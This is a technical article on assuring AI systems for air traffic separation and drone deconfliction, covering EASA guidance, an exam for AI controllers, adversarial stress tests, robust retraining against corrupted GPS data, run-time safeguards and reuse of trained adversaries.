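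In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They prepare for AI levels 1 and 2 and cover data-driven systems, including supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week comment period on draft technical guidance that adds reinforcement learning and level 3.

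EASA wants evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, the conditions it is designed for. It suggests asking developers whether their tests cover normal, abnormal and "edge-case" conditions and how the results are used in the safety assessment. For a separation system, one such condition would be an aircraft that does not give way. If the developer excluded that condition from the declared domain, something else, such as a human controller, would have to handle it.

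Developers can use the difficult cases found by adversarial tests to decide what to fix and to check later versions. The tests can also provide the failure policy from which importance sampling starts. But they cannot certify that a system is safe because, as Katz and colleagues point out, stress tests do not cover every possible scenario. A high failure count doesn't establish that a system is unsafe either, since the failures may be unavoidable or extremely rare in service.

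### Examining an AI like a trainee controller

Even a complete count of losses of separation would leave out much of what human controllers have to demonstrate. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave two AI controllers a version of the exam that UK trainees take. The University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, which trains and employs controllers, collaborated on the work.

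The exam comes from a five-month basic course that follows the UK regulator's requirements. Each AI controls three 30-minute simulated exercises that its developers have not seen. An instructor watches and writes a report on four competencies: safety, controlling, planning, and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A separate assessor reads the reports and grades each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in all four to pass. The exam does not cover radio communication or human factors, which trainees also have to master.

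Neither candidate used reinforcement learning. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimization algorithm to adjust each aircraft's planned route and altitudes. In January 2025, Hawk was unsatisfactory in all four competencies, and Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination. The developers revised Hawk in response to the written comments, for example by making it identify conflicts earlier. In August, Hawk was satisfactory in every competency except safety.

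In comments on safety, the assessor said that both systems kept the aircraft separated. The systems failed because trainees must also ensure separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. For example, a controller may clear an aircraft to climb only to a level 1,000 feet below crossing traffic, instead of trusting that the two will pass at different times. Hawk's record included one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

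Both systems would have scored perfectly in these exercises under MAHAST's failed-aircraft count. DD-MARL might do badly under the stricter standard, because it revises speeds every 12 seconds and often depends on later changes to keep aircraft apart. MAHAST's communication-loss scenarios, in which some aircraft stop adjusting their speed, test for a related weakness.

Human grading is less precise than a count of failures. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 recorded runs, some performed by trainees and others by the AI systems. The instructors' rankings agreed moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.59, and were equally consistent for trainees and AI systems.

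Three half-hour exercises are also far too few to reveal a rare failure, and the basic course is only an early stage of a controller's training. Carvell and colleagues plan to publish an open version of the exam with hand-designed and automatically generated scenarios, and to discuss with the regulator how such an exam could become part of a formal assurance process.

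## Retraining the system and testing it again

Lipkis and colleagues tested ACAS sXu both to guide changes during its development and to support its final certification. Guo and colleagues likewise suggest that the failures MAHAST finds could help experts revise the tested system, DD-MARL. They report no retraining experiment, so their results do not show whether a revised DD-MARL would lose fewer aircraft to an adversary.

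### Ways to use a failure

If a system follows written rules, developers can correct the rule that failed. For example, the altitude controller that sent out its latest plan instead of its best one needs only a small change. DD-MARL's decisions come instead from tens of thousands of weights, and changing them to fix one situation may alter its behavior in others.

Developers can instead add the failure to the training traffic, for example by replaying the adversary's recorded speed changes in some episodes. The recording does not react to the aircraft being trained, so training can reward a manoeuvre that a live adversary would have countered.

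Training against a live adversary closes this loophole. The system and the adversary can learn at the same time or take turns, so that each new version of one faces the latest version of the other. This takes more computation, and training may keep returning to the same weaknesses. For example, the system may learn to handle an aircraft that slows down in front of it but forget how to handle one at the crossing, and the adversary then goes back to the crossing.

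Both kinds of retraining work only on avoidable failures. When an adversary copies an aircraft's speed all the way to the crossing, every available action ends in a loss of separation. No action does better than the critic predicted, so PPO learns nothing useful from the episode. Too much hostile traffic during retraining could make the system overcautious and slow down for aircraft that would have given way.

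The remaining option is a run-time safeguard, which changes the network's inputs or its choice of action during flight without changing its weights.

### Training drones with corrupted GPS data

Zongo and colleagues (March 2026) retrained a separation policy against an adversary. Their experiment shows how retraining can repair a policy, but not how DD-MARL would respond to it, because their adversary corrupts GPS data instead of flying an aircraft.

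The simulated drones, modelled on Amazon's MK30, fly along two routes of about 10 kilometres that cross and later merge. Once a second, the policy can raise or lower a drone's speed by 2.57 metres per second or leave it unchanged. Each drone observes up to five neighbours within 500 metres. All positions come from GPS, so errors can affect a drone's own position and its neighbours' at the same time.

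Zongo and colleagues first train an ordinary policy and its critic on accurate data with PPO, then freeze both. Next, they train a robust policy while the adversary corrupts each observation with probability R, which they vary between 0 and 50%. The reward still depends on the true positions, so a drone that comes too close to another is penalized whatever its data showed.

The adversary calculates the corrupted observation as

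S − κ · sign(∇V(S))

Here S is the true state and V is the frozen critic's prediction of future reward. The gradient, ∇V(S), shows how V changes when each number in S rises slightly, and κ is the largest error allowed in each number. Zongo and colleagues allow 60 metres for each position coordinate, 2 metres per second for speed and 5 degrees for heading. Reflections from tall buildings cause GPS errors of 10 to 60 metres in cities, so the position limit is at the upper end of what drones already encounter without an attack.

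Suppose a neighbour's true coordinate is 200 metres ahead, and the critic predicts 0.001 more reward for each extra metre. The gradient is positive, so its sign is +1 and the adversary reports 200 − 60 = 140 metres. If the critic predicted 0.001 less reward per metre, the sign would be −1 and the adversary would report 260 metres. In both cases, the predicted reward falls by about 60 × 0.001 = 0.06. A steeper gradient would reduce the predicted reward more, but the shift would still be 60 metres.

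This formula needs only one gradient calculation per observation, whereas adversarial training usually searches for the worst error in many small steps. It is faster because it treats V as a straight line within the error limits. Zongo and colleagues prove that, for a smooth critic, the resulting inaccuracy grows at most with the square of the error limit. They give a weaker guarantee for critics like their own, which consist of straight pieces joined at sharp edges.

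The formula also finds the observation that the critic scores worst, which may not lead to the worst action. In the example with the positive gradient, the neighbour appears 60 metres closer than it is, so the drone receives a false alarm. This can do harm, because a drone that slows down for no reason may get too close to the one behind it. But an attacker who wants a collision may do better by making a nearby drone appear farther away.

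### Keeping the policy steady

Zongo and colleagues add two regularization terms, which are penalties that discourage certain kinds of policy, to the quantity that training minimizes:

PPO loss + 0.01 · L_inv + 0.01 · L_anchor

The invariance term, L_inv, compares the policy's action probabilities for the true observation with its probabilities for the corrupted one. The anchoring term, L_anchor, compares the robust policy with the frozen ordinary policy when both receive the true observation. Each term uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. (PPO's usual bonus for varied actions and the critic's own loss are also part of the full objective.)

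For example, suppose the policy would slow down, hold speed or speed up with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 on the true data, and 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 on the corrupted data. The divergence is

0.80 ln(0.80/0.30) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.40) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.30) = 0.55

Training can reduce this invariance penalty by making the two sets of probabilities more alike. The easiest way to do so is for the policy to ignore its observations and always give the same probabilities, which makes the penalty zero but the policy useless. The anchoring term prevents this by penalizing the policy for moving away from one that already keeps drones apart.

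Zongo and colleagues checked this with an ablation, removing one term at a time. With the invariance term alone, near mid-air collisions (NMACs) were frequent even on accurate data. With the anchoring term alone, the policy performed well at low corruption but deteriorated sharply when the adversary corrupted more than about half of the observations. This suggests that the invariance term matters mainly under heavy corruption. The version with both terms performed best overall.

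They also prove an upper limit on the expected loss of reward:

γR/(1 − γ) · Q_max · √(2B)

B is the average value of the invariance term, Q_max is the largest possible size of the total future reward, and γ is the discount factor, set to 0.99 in training. The limit grows in proportion to R, the share of corrupted observations. The limit is loose, because two total rewards can never differ by more than 2 Q_max, and with 35% corruption it adds information only if B is below about 0.0017. Zongo and colleagues do not report the value of B achieved in training. The limit also applies to reward, so it can't be converted directly into a number of NMACs.

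### How much the retraining helped

Zongo and colleagues compared the two policies over 100 simulated episodes, counting an NMAC when drones came within 100 metres of each other. Both policies were about equally safe with accurate data. The ordinary policy stayed near zero NMACs until the adversary corrupted about 25% of observations, and the robust policy until about 35%. At 95% corruption, the ordinary policy averaged about 18 NMACs per episode and the robust policy about 5.

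Retraining cut NMACs from 18 to 5 per episode, which is a large fall, but five would still be unacceptable in service. Retraining helped less at moderate corruption, since it moved the point at which NMACs begin to rise by only about ten percentage points.

The simulated errors are also easier to handle than a sustained attack. The adversary decides independently at each step whether to corrupt the data, so at 35% corruption, the probability of ten corrupted observations in a row is about 1 in 36,000. A drone usually gets accurate data again within a second or two. A real spoofer may take over a receiver and then slowly move the reported position away from the true one, producing a long run of errors that are consistent with one another. Zongo and colleagues expect the robust policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent.

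The paper does not compare its method with other robust training methods, so the results show that training on corrupted data helps, but not that the gradient formula is necessary. Training on random errors of up to 60 metres might have produced much of the same improvement with less computation.

### The adversary in the final test

During training, the adversary always uses the frozen critic from the first phase. Zongo and colleagues chose this so that the adversary would keep attacking the same weaknesses instead of changing with the policy. They state that both policies flew under the same conditions in the final comparison, but they do not report recalculating the adversary from the robust policy's own critic.

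If the second test reused the training adversary, the comparison favours the robust policy. The ordinary policy faced an attack calculated from its own critic, while the robust policy faced one it had practised against. Retraining may have changed the robust policy's weaknesses. Suppose the old critic has a positive gradient for some coordinate and the new critic has a negative one. The training adversary always subtracts 60 metres in that situation, whereas an adversary recalculated from the new critic would add 60. The robust policy would then receive a position 120 metres from the corrupted one it had learned to handle.

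In the experiments by Gleave and colleagues, the retrained runner beat the old blocker but lost to a new one, and the same could happen here. Testing for this would take little computation, because recalculating the adversary requires one gradient per observation. A more demanding test would train a new adversary with PPO to cause actual NMACs, since the formula targets only the critic's prediction.

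### A safeguard without retraining

In *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021) designed the safety module that later became part of Guo's dissertation. They had considered adding safety constraints to the training itself, but they thought this would make training intractable because the constraints depend on one another when there are many aircraft. They tried the module on the attention-based successor to DD-MARL, with dropout, which randomly switches off units, added to two of its layers.

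At each decision, the module takes these steps:

1. Make five copies of the observation and add random noise to each, shifting every number by up to a tenth of its range.
2. Run each copy through the network five times, switching off each unit in the two layers with a probability of 20%.
3. For each copy, choose one action at random, in proportion to how often the five runs selected it.
4. Fly the action that wins the most votes among the five copies.

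An action chosen by this vote is less likely to depend on a small error in the data or on how a few units in the network happen to behave. Guo, Brittain and Wei trained the network in one simple sector and tested it in three more complex ones, with 50 simulations for each setting. The table shows how many aircraft got through without losing separation, apparently out of 30.

| Sector | No safeguard | Noise only | Dropout only | Both |
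|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 28.60 | 27.21 | 27.60 |
| C | 25.69 | 29.93 | 30.00 | 29.81 |
| D | 23.48 | 25.40 | 26.20 | 25.05 |

Every version of the safeguard helped in every sector. But the full module was never the best version, and in sectors C and D it did slightly worse than either of its parts alone. Without a measure of spread, it is unclear whether these small differences are real. In sector D, about five aircraft per simulation still lost separation with the full module.

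The module helped most in heavy traffic. When aircraft entered sector C every 2.6 to 3 minutes, it raised the number that got through from 18.80 to 29.20. When they entered every 6 to 10 minutes, the number rose from 28.00 to 30.00.

These tests involve unfamiliar sectors but no hostile aircraft. The module might also help against an adversary, whose behavior is also unfamiliar to the network. But if the network has never learned a suitable response to an uncooperative aircraft, voting among its usual actions will not produce one. Running MAHAST with and without the module would show whether it helps, if the tester trained new adversaries against the protected system.

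### Switching policies under attack

In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) train several policies and switch between them during flight, rather than relying on a single robust policy to handle attacks of every strength. Their drone flies to a destination past moving obstacles and receives the position and speed of the closest one.

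Each robust policy learns alongside a live adversary that controls part of its action:

executed action = (1 − α) · policy's action + α · adversary's action

If α is 0.2, a steering value of 1 from the policy and 0 from the adversary gives the drone a value of 0.8. The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's, and both learn at the same time. Repeating the training with different values of α produces a set of policies prepared for different strengths of interference, to which an ordinary policy is added.

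During flight, the attack is on the observations instead of the actions. The drone chooses a policy by discounted Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among options whose success rates may change. It works as follows:

1. For each policy, draw a plausible success rate at random, based on that policy's past successes and failures.
2. Use the policy with the highest draw.
3. Shrink all the old counts by a fixed factor, then add the new success or failure.

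Shrinking the counts keeps the drone from relying too long on an outdated record. Suppose a policy has 80 successes and 20 failures, and the drone then uses other policies for 20 steps. If the counts shrink by 10% per step, they fall to about 9.7 and 2.4. The estimated success rate is still 80%, but its standard deviation rises from 4 to 11 percentage points. The draws vary more, so the drone is more likely to try different policies when the attack changes.

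Panda and Guo score success by comparing the critic's predictions on accurate data with its predictions on corrupted data. A policy is more likely to score a success when these predictions shift less, so a success does not mean that the drone avoided a conflict. The measure can be misleading, because a critic that hardly reacts to its inputs would also show a small shift. In a real attack, the drone would not have the accurate data needed for the comparison, although predictions stored from earlier flights might serve as a substitute.

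Panda and Guo report that their system produced shorter flight paths and more conflict-free flights than robust methods that do not switch between policies, both under attacks that use the network's gradients and under spoofing. They call the system "antifragile", meaning that it improves under attack, but their proof that its expected reward keeps rising shows only that a lower limit on the reward rises. The reward itself may not rise, and a reward with a maximum cannot keep rising at a steady rate forever. Their argument better supports the claim that if an attack stays the same for long enough, the drone will usually settle on the policy whose predictions shift least. The drone cannot become safer than the best policy in the set allows.

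### Why a changed system needs a new search

After any of these repairs, replaying the old failures is a poor way to find the weaknesses that remain. A retrained DD-MARL may pass a recorded test only because its aircraft now reach the crossing at a different time, even though it still has the same weakness.

Retraining can also create failures that the old system did not have. Every aircraft runs a copy of the same network, so if retraining made them slow down early, this would affect the aircraft behind, the traffic on the other route and how they all respond. Replaying the old failures would not test these effects. Run-time safeguards raise the same problem because they also change how the aircraft behave, even though they leave the network's weights unchanged.

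However, a new search takes a long time. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2019), training an adversarial car to cause a collision while changing lanes took 2.5 hours to reach a success rate of 71%, and 9.4 hours to reach 76%. A team that revises its system every week would have to spend a similar amount of time on each revision.

### Reusing a trained adversary

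Qin and colleagues therefore keep the adversary's policy instead of a list of its moves. The policy reacts to the current situation, so it may still cause failures after the tested system changes. They also prove that it must cause a failure if the old and new systems stay within a distance ε of each other at every step and the original failure exceeds the failure threshold by more than ε.

Suppose an adversary comes within 2.2 nautical miles of a tested aircraft, which is 0.8 miles inside the 3-mile minimum. If a software update never changes the distance between the two by more than 0.5 miles, they will still come within 2.7 miles, and the old adversary will still cause a loss of separation.

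This guarantee covers minor updates but not successful repairs. Retraining that prevents the failure must change the distance by at least 0.8 miles, so the condition no longer holds. An experiment is then needed to show whether the old adversary can find another failure.

Qin and colleagues tested this in a simple chase on a grid. The system under test was a hand-written program that fled from an adversary, which had to get close to it within a time limit. They trained the adversary with PPO on a 4-by-4 grid, where the program moved two cells at a time. They then changed the grid or the program's speed without retraining the adversary and tried every starting position.

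| Test | Starting positions | Reused adversary succeeds | Random adversary succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 240 | 67.9% | 2.9% |
| 5-by-5 grid | 600 | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| 10-by-10 grid | 9,900 | 9.3% | 0.3% |
| Program moves 1 cell | 240 | 67.9% | 7.1% |
| Program moves 4 cells | 240 | 72.5% | 2.9% |

The adversary handled small changes well but succeeded in only 9.3% of cases on the largest grid. That is still far better than random moves, but a tester who saw only this figure might conclude that the program had become much safer. The test with four-cell moves is also easier than it looks, because a four-cell move on a 4-by-4 grid always ends outside the map, so the extra speed gives the program no real advantage.

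In another experiment, Qin and colleagues divided each cell of a 10-by-10 grid into smaller cells, so that the program could move in smaller steps, while the adversary kept the policy it had learned against the original program. The adversary succeeded less often as the program changed more, in 89% of tests when each cell was divided 3 by 3 and 78% when it was divided 5 by 5.

The tested systems in these experiments have not learned to resist the adversary. The fleeing program follows the same basic strategy throughout, and the reuse tests in the driving studies change only the starting positions and speeds. A retrained separation system would be harder for an old adversary to defeat, because its developers would have changed it to prevent the failures that the adversary causes.

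A reused adversary is most useful as a quick first check. If it still causes avoidable losses of separation, developers can reject the new version without training another adversary. If it causes none, they need to train a new adversary, preferably several times from different random starting weights, and repeat the tests in ordinary traffic.
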